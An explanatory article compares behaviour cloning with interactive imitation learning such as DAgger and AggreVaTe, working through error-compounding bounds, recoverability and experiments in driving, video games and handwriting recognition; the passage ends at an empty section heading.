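# Interactive training with live feedback compared with behaviour cloning from recordings

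## Two ways to train a policy from people

Developers have two main ways to train a machine to act by learning from people. In behaviour cloning, people perform the task, a recorder stores what they saw and did, and a neural network learns to reproduce their choices from that fixed set of recordings. In interactive training, the partly trained system performs the task, people (or a program standing in for them) correct or score what it did, and the developers retrain it on that feedback, repeating the process over many rounds. Behaviour cloning is simpler to set up and usually safer, since an unfinished system doesn't have to act during training. Interactive training takes more work per round, but it provides information about the situations the system gets into, which often differ from the ones people recorded.

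A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. For lane keeping in openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, the policy is a neural network that takes the last two seconds of camera images and outputs a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. The car uses only the curvature, and a conventional cruise control sets the speed. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai trains this policy on human driving.

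The *state* is the situation in which the policy has to choose an action, including the road ahead and the car's position and direction on it. Cameras never capture all of that. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats the network's input as the full state for simplicity, which is also adequate for lane keeping. A *trajectory* is one run of the task, recorded as a sequence of states and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on), and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in it. A minute of driving sampled five times a second has a horizon of 300. The *expert* is the person or model whose actions count as correct, in this case the drivers whose trips comma.ai recorded. The *user* is the person who later sits in the car with the system switched on, and who may drive better or worse than the expert.

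### Copying a fixed set of recordings

A behaviour-cloning project starts with people driving. At every step the recorder stores a pair: the state, and the action that the driver took in it. The developers cut all the trajectories into such pairs, M of them in total, and search for the network parameters θ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Where the driver chooses from a finite set of actions, this means minimising the loss

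L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ, θ)

in which π(aⱼ | sⱼ, θ) is the probability that the policy gives, in state sⱼ, to the action that the driver took there. A policy that gives the driver's choice a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that pair; at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.3. For a continuous quantity such as steering, a common loss is the squared difference between the policy's output and the driver's. Either way this is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure that also teaches networks to label photographs. When the loss stops falling, the developers fix the parameters and install the policy.

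On the road, each action affects the next image, but the loss treats the pairs as independent. Turning the wheel slightly late puts the car a little to the right, and the next image shows the lane from there. An experienced driver seldom drifts, so the recordings contain few such images and few examples of how to recover. This difference between the states in the training data and those met in use is called *distribution shift*, and because of it a low loss on recordings does not guarantee good driving. Goff and colleagues compared a cloned policy with two trained by driving in simulators. All three used the same network and the same source of human driving, but not the same amount of computation. The cloned policy came closest to human drivers on held-out recordings, but it settled properly in its lane in only 5 of 24 simulated tests, while each of the others did so in all 24.

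### Closing the loop

Interactive training lets the policy's own driving into the data. In its standard form, an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a round runs like this:

1. The current policy drives, and the recorder stores the states it reaches.
2. The expert supplies the right action for each of those states, whatever the policy did there.
3. The developers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and retrain the policy on the whole collection.
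4. The retrained policy drives, and the next round begins.

Data from states that the current policy itself reached are *on-policy data*.

Supplying the right action is difficult. A driver can't safely let the car drift towards the verge while dictating steering angles. Goff and colleagues therefore run the loop in simulators built from recorded drives, with a second network as the expert. That network receives the position the human driver reached a few seconds later and computes a path there from wherever the policy has drifted. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also starts from openpilot, uses a program with access to the map to plot a path that returns to the lane over two to three seconds. With robots, a person often supplies the right actions by *takeover*, controlling the robot for part of the run. In *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), operators use motorised arms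 that move with the robot's. They take control by touching a grip and return it by letting go.

Researchers differ on whether training without a human in the loop counts as "interactive". Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, reserve the term for human feedback, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, apply it to any expert the learner can query during training. In the wider sense, *interactive imitation* is training in which the learner acts and an expert, human or not, supplies the right actions for the states the learner reached.

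### Three changes under one name

Moving from recordings to a closed loop can change three things. The states in the data may come from the expert's runs or from the learner's. The feedback may contain the right action or only a score. And the developers may collect data once, or again after every update, so that each batch shows the mistakes of the latest policy and not those it has already unlearned. None of these choices forces the others, as the usual methods show. (Reinforcement learning, in the table, is training that adjusts a policy to raise its score.)

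| Method | Whose states | What the learner receives | New data after each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert's | Right action | No |
| A single batch of corrections | Learner's, from one version | Right action | No |
| DAgger | Learner's | Right action | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from old logs | Those in the logs | Score | No |
| Reinforcement learning with new runs | Learner's | Score | Yes |
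| On-policy distillation | Learner's | Teacher's score for every token | Yes |

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, similarly separates the source of the states from the source of the signal for language models, and objects that the names of algorithms conflate the two. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In distillation, for example, a student model learns from a teacher model, but the name doesn't specify whether the states come from the teacher's text, a dataset or the student's own writing.

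Even the narrower term "on-policy distillation" covers two kinds of feedback, scores and corrections. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines' account of its own experiments, the teacher scores each token the student wrote. In the variant that worked best for Nie, the teacher corrects the student by writing a short continuation from the point the student had reached, and the student learns to copy it.

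Most disputed comparisons change two or three of these things at once. Comparing a cloned policy with DAgger changes both the states and the repetition. Comparing a language model that copied written answers with one that went through reinforcement learning changes all three, so if reinforcement learning does better, it is unclear whether the model needed its own states, a different kind of signal or fresher data. Ai and colleagues treat repetition as a separate choice. In simulation, they compare corrections collected in a single round with corrections collected over several, using the same number of trajectories.

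The *Lao Siji* experiments test the parts of the training loop more thoroughly. The training data include recorded states with the driver's real path as the target, and recorded states seen from a position artificially shifted up to a metre to the side. They also include states from the policy's own driving, some with a path from the map program and some with no target, only a penalty for plans that pass too close to road edges or other vehicles. Gao and colleagues trained with different combinations of these data and tested the results in the same simulator. They found that the policy's own states helped only with supervision attached, and that the first two of five rounds brought most of the gain. Samples with a target path outnumbered those without one by 273,000 to 41,000, so the comparison between these two kinds of feedback doesn't separate the effect of the kind from the effect of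 the amount.

### Corrections, scores and hints

In *corrective feedback*, the teacher supplies the right action, as when a driving instructor reaches over and turns the wheel two degrees to the left. Welte and Rayyes distinguish absolute corrections, which replace the policy's action, from relative ones, which only shift it ("a bit further left"). Both require a teacher who knows how to do the task.

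*Evaluative feedback* rates what the policy did without naming a better action. A passenger might give the drive three stars out of five, or pick the smoother of two drives. Judging takes less skill than driving, but the learner has to find the better action by trial, which takes more runs, some of them risky on a real road. The learner also benefits from more frequent scores. Thinking Machines compare this to chess, where a player gets far more information from a teacher who grades every move, from blunder to brilliant, than from the result of the game, which is a single score for all the moves.

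*Implicit feedback* is evaluative feedback that developers infer from what users do anyway. For example, a driver who switches lane keeping off after a minute may be dissatisfied with it. This is weak evidence, since she may simply have reached her exit, and rewards based on it are ambiguous for the same reason. comma.ai tracks the share of driving time for which its users keep openpilot engaged, but it does so to measure how well a policy does in the field, not to train it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists implicit feedback as a separate kind, alongside rewards and corrections. For training, however, it resembles a score because it doesn't show what action would have been better.

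One event can supply more than one kind of feedback. When a driver grabs the wheel, the grab is evaluative and the steering that follows is corrective. Welte and Rayyes describe methods that use only the grab. These methods train the policy to make interventions less likely and ignore what the person did next, which gives some protection against poor corrections. Developers also choose who starts the exchange. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that an algorithm can query the expert for labels, a robot can request help when its own estimates look bad, or a person can step in unasked, and that developers can decide separately how much weight to give the resulting data.

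### What a fair comparison holds equal

Comparing two training methods requires giving both the same budget. Researchers can measure this budget in trajectories, labelled states, minutes of human time or computation, but methods that match on one measure rarely match on the others.

Trajectories are the easiest to count. Ai and colleagues gave one policy 100 additional demonstrations and a second policy 100 trajectories with corrections, and trained both for the same number of training steps. But a demonstration adds every one of its steps to the data, whereas a corrected run adds essentially only the steps in which the operator held control. So the two policies received different numbers of labelled states, meaning states for which the expert supplied an action.

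Suppose instead that the budget is 3,000 labelled states. In the lane-keeping case, with a horizon of 300, that covers either ten recorded drives, in which neighbouring images are almost identical, or one state from each of 3,000 drives by the policy. Li and Zhang explain that no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning in general when the budget is counted in whole trajectories, but one can when it is counted in labelled states, provided that the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss in performance.

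The two kinds of label may also differ in cost. A driver produces 300 pairs a minute just by driving, while labelling somebody else's drive means studying each image and working out what to do. Li and Zhang write C for the cost of an interactive label divided by the cost of a recorded one. The budget for 3,000 recorded pairs covers 1,000 interactive labels at C = 3 but only 300 at C = 10, so an interactive method that outperforms behaviour cloning at C = 3 may well do worse than it at C = 10.

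Human minutes are a closer measure of what a project pays for, but the total depends on what counts as work. An operator who supervises a robot may steer for ten seconds and watch for seventy, so corrections take little time only if watching isn't counted. The real-world household tasks of Ai and colleagues take about 83 seconds on average. At that length, 100 runs occupy someone for well over two hours with either method, not including the time spent putting objects back between runs.

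Closed-loop training usually looks worst on computation, because the policy has to run to produce its data. *LaWanle* (2026), a study that also trains openpilot in rounds, reports about 28 GPU-hours for collecting closed-loop data and about 8 for all the training (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), both methods learned from 4,000 simulated episodes, but with one type of expert, interactive learning took more than twice as long to train.

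The result of a single experiment can also change severalfold depending on how compute is counted. Thinking Machines started from one partly trained model and compared the compute needed to raise its score on a mathematics benchmark from 60% to 70% by on-policy distillation and by copying more of a teacher's answers, extrapolating the figure for copying from a shorter run. If the teacher's answers already exist, on-policy distillation needs about a ninth of the arithmetic operations that copying does, or roughly an eighteenth of the GPU-hours. If someone still has to generate the answers, it needs about a thirtieth of the operations.

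## How copying errors accumulate, and how DAgger corrects them

Closed-loop training takes more resources per round than copying recordings, so developers need a reason to expect a better policy from it. The classic reason is that a cloned policy's mistakes change what it sees next, which leads to further mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this gives a bound on cost that grows with the square of the horizon. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger and proved that the learned policy's cost grows only in proportion to the horizon, as long as the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes.

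### From one mistake to many

Suppose each step of a run receives a penalty between 0 and 1, so the total penalty for a run of H steps is at most H. In lane keeping, the penalty might be 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the share of steps in the expert's runs at which the policy would choose a different action. Developers can estimate ε from recordings held out of training.

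Up to its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert's runs reach. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. After the mistake, the policy may face a state that no recording covers. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and all H − t + 1 steps from t to the end cost 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up these costs over all the steps at which the policy could go wrong:

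Σ (H − t + 1) εₜ ≤ H Σ εₜ = H²ε

The last equality holds because ε is the average of the εₜ. A cloned policy's cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. One factor of H is the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other is the most steps that a mistake can spoil. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the bound would be Hε, or 0.1.

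Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which growth of this kind occurs. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as its input. In training, that input is always correct, and the program errs at a rate of ε. In use, the program has to rely on its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes in a sequence of length H is then

H/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

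To see where this formula comes from, take items with two possible values, on and off. Suppose that each value has its own correct successor, so a wrong input leads to a wrong output unless the program errs again and the two errors cancel. If pₜ is the probability that output t is wrong, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − ε) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)ε

with p₀ = 0. The solution is pₜ = [1 − (1 − 2ε)^t] / 2, and adding up these probabilities from t = 1 to H gives the formula above.

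At ε = 0.001, the first output is wrong 0.1% of the time, the tenth 1.0% and the hundredth 9.1%. The program makes about 4.7 mistakes on average over 100 outputs and about 17.7 over 200. If mistakes did not feed back into the input, it would average 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes, although the program's error rate on correct inputs stays the same.

Such examples prove that a policy can have a low error rate on recordings and still perform very badly, but not that cloning would produce that policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, cloning makes no mistakes once it has seen one expert trajectory. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty under certain conditions.

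Engineers have seen one mistake lead to more since the first neural networks steered cars in the late 1980s. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a typical case in which a car approaches a yellow light. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a fraction of a second ago. If the network receives the previous action as an input, it can predict the recorded actions almost perfectly by repeating it. On the road, the previous action is the network's own, so when it eventually brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

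Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to ordinary distribution shift, made worse because the policy's actions feed into its inputs. Other researchers had blamed causal confusion, in which the network learns to rely on something that accompanies the driver's decisions without causing them. But in the experiments Spencer and colleagues examined, the network had access to everything that influenced the expert's action, so cloning would have learned the right rule given unlimited data from all states and a model able to represent the expert. If they are right, more recordings of the same kind won't help much, but data from the states that the policy itself reaches should.

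### The full algorithm

The most direct way to get such data is to train a separate policy for every step. The expert demonstrates the first step, and the developers train a policy on it. That policy then takes the first step, the expert demonstrates the second, and the developers train a second policy on that, continuing until every step has its own policy. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states that it will meet in use, including states that earlier policies reached by mistake. Ross and Bagnell proposed this method, called forward training, in 2010. But a minute of driving at five steps a second would need 300 policies, and the developers couldn't stop training until they had finished the last one.

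Their other proposal, SMILe, needs no separate policy for each step. It mixes all the policies trained so far and picks one of them at random whenever it has to act. Some of the policies in the mixture are poor, however, and the car sometimes obeys one of those. DAgger produces a single policy that always does the same thing in the same state. To the loop of running, labelling and retraining, the full algorithm adds a mixing weight, β, in each round and a selection at the end. With π* for the expert and π̂ᵢ for the learner's policy in round i, the policy that acts in that round is

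πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ

At each step the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and the learner chooses it otherwise. After N rounds, the developers keep whichever of the learner's policies did best on validation.

Developers usually set β to 1 in the first round, so the expert controls every step and the round amounts to behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 from the second round on. Developers can also lower it gradually, for example by halving it every round. They do this because early policies get stuck or crash in ways that later ones won't, so many labels from their runs are of little use. An expert who acts some of the time gets the run moving again. The guarantee requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero. This condition is needed because the states the learner reaches with the expert's help differ somewhat from those it would reach alone.

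The expert's labels go into the dataset but have no effect on the run. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a teacher who supplies a steering angle at every moment while the learner controls the car. This is easy for a program but not for a person, who has to react quickly without seeing any result of their own steering. Spencer and colleagues consider this way of labelling impractical in many settings.

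Developers retrain on the data from all rounds so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle earlier situations. Once a policy can steer back from the verge, it spends little time there, so its latest runs contain few examples of how to return. If developers trained only on those runs, the policy could lose the skill.

### Why one of the policies has to do well

Each new policy reaches new states, where it may do as badly as its predecessor did on the old ones, so this loop might never produce a better policy. Ross and colleagues rule this out with a result from online learning, the theory of learners that have to make decisions in rounds.

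In each round of online learning, the learner commits to a policy. It then sees that round's loss function, which may differ from all earlier ones, and incurs the loss. Its *regret* is its average loss minus that of the single policy that would have done best across all the rounds. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, however the loss functions change.

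In DAgger, the loss function for round i is the average disagreement with the expert on the states that policy i reaches. Policy i's loss in round i is therefore its error on its own states, which is the error that matters in use. Retraining on all the data chooses the policy that would have had the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. This strategy, called Follow-the-Leader, is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point).

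The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that over 20 rounds the policies' errors on their own states average 3%, and that the best single policy would have averaged 2% on those same states. The regret is then one percentage point. At least one of the 20 policies must be no worse than the average, so at least one has an error of 3% or less on its own states. With more rounds the regret shrinks, and the guaranteed error approaches the 2% that the best single policy achieves on the collected data. (If β is above zero, there is an additional term, which also shrinks.)

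According to Bagnell, either the aggregated data must become too difficult for any available policy to fit, or one of the policies must learn to imitate the expert well on the states it visits itself. That policy may not be the last one, so the algorithm ends with validation. The validation has to use runs by the policies themselves, because the expert's recordings would give an error rate on the states the expert visits rather than those the policies visit. Bagnell adds that in practice the last policy is often good enough.

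The theorem has conditions that real projects seldom meet. Strong convexity holds for the regularised linear models that Ross and colleagues used, but not for neural networks. Bagnell reports that DAgger works remarkably well without strong convexity, because many learning algorithms are stable enough from round to round. The theorem also requires many rounds. The number grows roughly in proportion to H if each round collects unlimited data, and with H² in the basic version of the proof if each round collects only a few runs. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds on tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, so the theorem does not guarantee the good results they got.

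### What recoverability adds

A policy that rarely disagrees with the expert in the states it visits can still perform badly if a single wrong action does lasting damage. *Recoverability*, μ, measures that damage. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the run if the policy takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. Then μ is the maximum of Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) over all states, actions and steps.

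If one wrong turn of the wheel puts the car outside its lane for three steps before the expert can bring it back, μ is 3. If the car goes over a cliff, the expert can do nothing, and μ can be as large as H. For actions such as steering angles, the learner almost never matches the expert exactly, so small deviations need to do little harm. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for this: the cost of the rest of the run changes by at most μ for each unit of change in the action.

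The bound on DAgger's cost follows from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let Jₜ be the expected cost of a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. The expert acts throughout when t = 0, and the learner does when t = H, so the learner's expected cost minus the expert's is the sum of the H differences Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁. (Ross and colleagues write T for H and u for μ.)

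Each of these differences is easy to bound. In both runs the learner acts up to step t − 1, so both reach step t with the same distribution of states. In both, the expert acts from step t + 1 on. Only the action at step t can differ. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action there, the costs are equal. If they wouldn't, the learner's choice adds at most μ, by the definition of μ. Writing ε′ₜ for the probability that they disagree on the states the learner reaches at step t, and ε′ for its average over the run, the total is

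J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ (Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁) ≤ μ Σ ε′ₜ = μHε′

With H = 100, μ = 3 and an error rate of 0.001, this comes to 0.3. The H²ε bound for cloning was 10.

That comparison overstates DAgger's advantage, however, because the two bounds use different error rates. The cloning bound uses ε, the error rate on the expert's states, while DAgger's uses ε′, the error rate on the learner's own states. ε′ can be considerably larger, because a network of the same size has to fit more varied states. The expert's car is mostly near the middle of the lane and pointing forwards, while the learner's may also be drifting, skidding or facing the verge. At μ = 3 and H = 100, DAgger has the smaller bound as long as ε′ is less than 33 times ε. If ε is 0.001, the cloning bound is 10, and DAgger's is 3 when ε′ is 0.01 but 15 when ε′ is 0.05. Both bounds are upper limits, so a smaller one doesn't guarantee a better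 policy.

Spencer and colleagues connect the two error rates by showing that if the cloned policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on its own states is at most Cε. The argument that replaces one step at a time then gives cloning a bound of CμHε. In the example, with C = 10, this lowers the bound from 10 to 3. Cloning is therefore much safer when the recordings include some recoveries, even rare ones. If the policy reaches states that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the bound returns to H²ε.

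DAgger also doesn't help much when mistakes are irreversible. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that μ can be as large as H, in which case μHε′ has the same quadratic form as the cloning bound. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in some tasks no algorithm can improve on cloning's dependence on H, even if it can query the expert during its own runs. The quadratic bound is therefore not just a weakness of the analysis. In these tasks, the policy occasionally reaches a state that didn't appear in any training run, guesses wrong and can't recover.

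Foster and colleagues find that, in many cases, a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss has a weaker guarantee than the one they prove for cloning. Li and Zhang address this weakness with a variant in which the expert labels the whole sequence of states from a run. According to their bounds, this variant needs no more data than cloning, even without any assumption about recoverability.

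### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In each, cloning and DAgger used the same kind of linear model and the same number of labelled states, so the comparison isolates the combined effect of where the states came from and DAgger's repeated collection of them. It doesn't control for labelling effort.

The first game was Super Tux Kart, a free racing game similar to Mario Kart. The kart moved at a fixed speed along a track floating in space, and the policy only had to steer. It chose a steering position five times a second from a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A human player supplied the correct joystick positions. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled states.

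The cloned policy didn't improve when it had more of the player's laps to learn from. The laps were all very similar, and none showed how to get back from the edge. Bagnell reports that the cloned policy fell three to four times per lap on average. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

These results also rule out two simpler explanations for the failure of cloning. Bagnell notes that the cloned policy's error on held-out data was close to its training error, so it hadn't just memorised the laps. The linear model could also handle the track, because DAgger used the same one and stayed on. But a linear model can't copy a human player exactly, so it matters which states it fits well. The player's own laps contain few states in which a mistake leads to a fall.

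In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that used the game's internal state to calculate the exact consequences of every move. The learner received only features of the image and its own recent actions, and chose which of four buttons to press five times a second. Each round added 5,000 labelled states, for a total of 100,000, which would have been a lot for a person to label. The score was the average distance Mario covered in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

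Here too, more demonstrations didn't help the cloned policy. It often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's runs included many such moments, and the planner labelled them. The resulting policy reached an average distance of 2,980 with the simplest choice of β, and 3,030 when the researchers halved β every round. They suspect the small difference arose because the planner, when it acted, freed Mario from obstacles and so produced more varied data. When β fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower and the score was still rising after 20 rounds.

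DAgger also outperformed SMILe and SEARN, an older iterative algorithm, in this game, but its best policy covered only about 70% of an average stage. The planner had information that the learner lacked, and more labels don't make up for that difference.

In the handwriting task, the program read each word from left to right, one character at a time, and used its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. The researchers split about 6,600 words, or 52,000 characters, into ten parts. They trained on nine parts and tested on the other, repeating this until each part had been the test set. The correct transcription served as the expert, so labelling the program's own states took no extra work.

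A classifier that looked at each character separately got 82% right. One trained with the correct previous letter as an extra input, as in behaviour cloning, reached 83.6%. DAgger trained on the program's own previous guesses instead and reached 85.5%, and SEARN did about as well. The gain is much smaller than in the games, as one would expect from the theory, because the average word has only eight characters and a wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input.

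These 2011 experiments established DAgger's reputation, but their policies minimised losses other than the logarithmic loss, the one for which cloning has its best guarantee. Foster and colleagues point out that studies of this sort typically don't vary the loss function. Nobody tested at the time how much of the gap a different loss would have closed.

Ross, Bagnell and others later used DAgger outside the simulator, training a small drone to fly between the trees of a dense forest by predicting a human pilot's sideways movements from camera images. Bagnell reports that it flew nearly as well as the pilot. It crashed largely because it lacked memory. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Labelling the learner's states can't fix this if the policy uses only the current image, because the tree is no longer in view. *Beyond Conservatism*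 (2026) still cites DAgger as the standard example of a method that obtains corrections on the learner's states. It also mentions an alternative, DART, which disturbs the expert during the demonstrations so that the recordings include some recoveries.

### Learning what a mistake costs

DAgger trains the policy to agree with the expert and treats every disagreement equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a road along a cliff. After the car goes over the edge, the expert just keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore disagree with the expert at only one step in 100, an error rate of 1%. This is consistent with the μHε′ bound, which is 100 when μ = 100 and H = 100, equal to the total loss of a completely failed run.

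AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), an alternative to DAgger, learns from the cost of each action. To collect one data point, the algorithm lets the current policy act up to a randomly chosen step. It then tries an action, which may be random, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. It records the state, the step, the action and the total cost from that step to the end. As in DAgger, it adds the new data to the old, then trains the next policy to choose actions with a low expected cost. One way is to fit a model that predicts the cost of every action and have the policy take the one with the lowest predicted cost.

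*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) shows that DAgger and AggreVaTe are closely related. In both, the learner receives a cost for every possible action in each state. DAgger assigns a cost of 0 to the expert's action and μ to every other action, while AggreVaTe estimates the costs from runs that the expert completed.

The difference matters when the model is too simple to copy the expert everywhere. Suppose one policy disagrees with the expert in 2% of its states, and each disagreement adds 0.1 to the cost. Another disagrees in only 0.5% of its states, but each disagreement adds 50. DAgger's labels favour the second policy because it disagrees less often. Over 100 steps, however, its mistakes add 25 to the expected cost, while the first policy's add 0.2. With enough rounds, AggreVaTe guarantees that the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most H times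 the average extra cost per step of the best policy the model can represent, measured on the collected states. This bound no longer multiplies every disagreement by the worst-case factor μ.

Collecting this information takes many runs. A DAgger run yields a label for every step, whereas an AggreVaTe run yields one data point. For H = 100, collecting 10,000 data points takes 100 runs with DAgger and 10,000 with AggreVaTe. Someone also has to define the cost function, and on a real road the expert would have to rescue the car from actions chosen at random. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable, then refining it with a smaller number of AggreVaTe runs. In tasks such as labelling text, a program can often calculate the remaining cost quickly without completing a run, so the number of runs matters less.

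AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much better than any policy the learner could represent. For example, suppose there is a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road without difficulty, so turning onto it has the lower recorded cost. The learner takes it too, but can't drive as precisely and eventually falls, although it could have managed the long road. The recorded costs are correct if the expert drives the rest of the way, but the learner drives alone when the policy is in use.

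For such cases, Ross and Bagnell propose reversing the roles. The run starts from a state that the expert would reach, the algorithm tries an action, and the learner's current policy finishes the run. The recorded cost is then what the learner would incur, including the fall. But this version depends on the states it starts from, so if the expert never takes the long road, the developers have to supply states from that road.

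## When asking the expert about the learner's own states helps

DAgger collects expert labels for the states the learner visits because the recordings may not cover them. These labels add little if a cloned policy seldom leaves the expert's path. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids the quadratic penalty when the learner's model can represent the expert and uses the same parameters at every step. In that setting, no interactive method can do better in general with the same number of trajectories. The case for interaction therefore rests on situations where the learner can't copy the expert exactly or the expert's recordings are faulty.

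### When cloning is enough

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the developers choose from a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Researchers call such an expert *realizable*. Let n be the number of demonstrations and R the largest total penalty that a run can incur. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the lowest logarithmic loss satisfies

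J(learner) − J(expert) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is the expected cost of a run and |Π| is the number of candidates. The horizon enters only through R. If every step can incur a penalty of up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. If only the final result counts, as with the answer to a maths problem, R is 1 and the length of the run makes no difference.

When all the candidates are deterministic, like the expert, a counting argument gives a bound of the same form. A candidate that contradicts one recorded action gives that action a probability of zero, so its logarithmic loss is infinite and cloning rejects it. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in 1% of the expert's runs has a probability of 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, of matching all 2,000 recorded demonstrations. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any candidate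 this bad matches them all is at most about 0.2%. The policy that cloning selects therefore almost certainly matches the expert from start to finish in at least 99% of the expert's runs.

The learner and the expert reach the same states with the same probabilities until they first disagree, so the share of runs with a disagreement is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting. If that share is 1% and each of those runs adds the full penalty of H, the added penalty averages 0.01H per run, which is 1 for a horizon of 100 and 10 for a horizon of 1,000.

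The older analysis gave H² because it counted wrong steps rather than runs that contain a wrong step. With a horizon of 100, an error rate of 1% can mean that one run in 100 goes wrong throughout, or that every run goes wrong once. The H²ε bound is 100 in both cases, which amounts to complete failure. But a policy that goes wrong in only one run in 100 adds at most 1 to the average cost. A policy that goes wrong once in every run could fail completely, though a single demonstration would reveal the problem.

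For candidate policies that assign probabilities to actions, Foster and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Logarithmic losses add up over a run, so minimising them selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. The squared distance between the learner's runs and the expert's then falls in proportion to 1/n, and the learner's performance falls short of the expert's by at most 4R times that squared distance.

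ln|Π| depends on how the developers build the policy. If one network chooses the action at every step, the number of candidates doesn't depend on the horizon. If every step has its own policy, as in forward training, a million candidates per step make a million to the power of H combinations, so ln|Π| is H times as large and the quadratic growth returns. Interaction helps in this case because DAgger's bound has μ in place of R. With H = 100 and μ = 3, DAgger's bound is about 33 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical systems share parameters across steps.

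With shared parameters, the remaining performance gap can affect interactive training as well as cloning. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two possible experts, in which μ is only 1. Even there, any algorithm, interactive or not, can fall short of the expert by at least a constant times H/n in expectation.

The result changes if the task has one more state, where a single label reveals which of the two experts the learner is dealing with. Neither expert ever visits this state. DAgger doesn't either, because it follows the expert's labels, so it still falls short of the expert by an amount that grows with H/n. An algorithm that deliberately visits the state needs only a few runs, whatever the horizon. The example is contrived, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that the learner's own states aren't necessarily the most informative ones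 to ask about.

Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy. The error then falls in proportion to 1/√n. If there is a penalty at every step, the number of demonstrations required can grow with H². This lower bound also holds for interactive methods.

Foster and colleagues trained experts by reinforcement learning to control a simulated two-legged walker and to play the Atari game Beamrider. They then cloned each expert into a network with the same architecture, which could therefore represent the expert exactly, and varied the length of the runs. With the total reward scaled to stay constant, longer runs did not increase the gap between clone and expert. This supports the claim about the horizon, but the experiments did not compare cloning with an interactive method.

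In simulations by Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), DAgger had a clear lead over behaviour cloning only when the learner was a simple linear model. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* tested both methods on 100 randomly generated grids of 15 by 15 cells. A simulated robot had 30 steps to reach a goal and stay there, while avoiding the 8% of cells that carried a penalty. With a probability of 0.16, it moved in a direction other than the one it chose. The expert was a planning program that had computed the best action for every cell, and both methods received the same amount of data. When the learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, which could represent the expert, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate.

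### Experts who make mistakes

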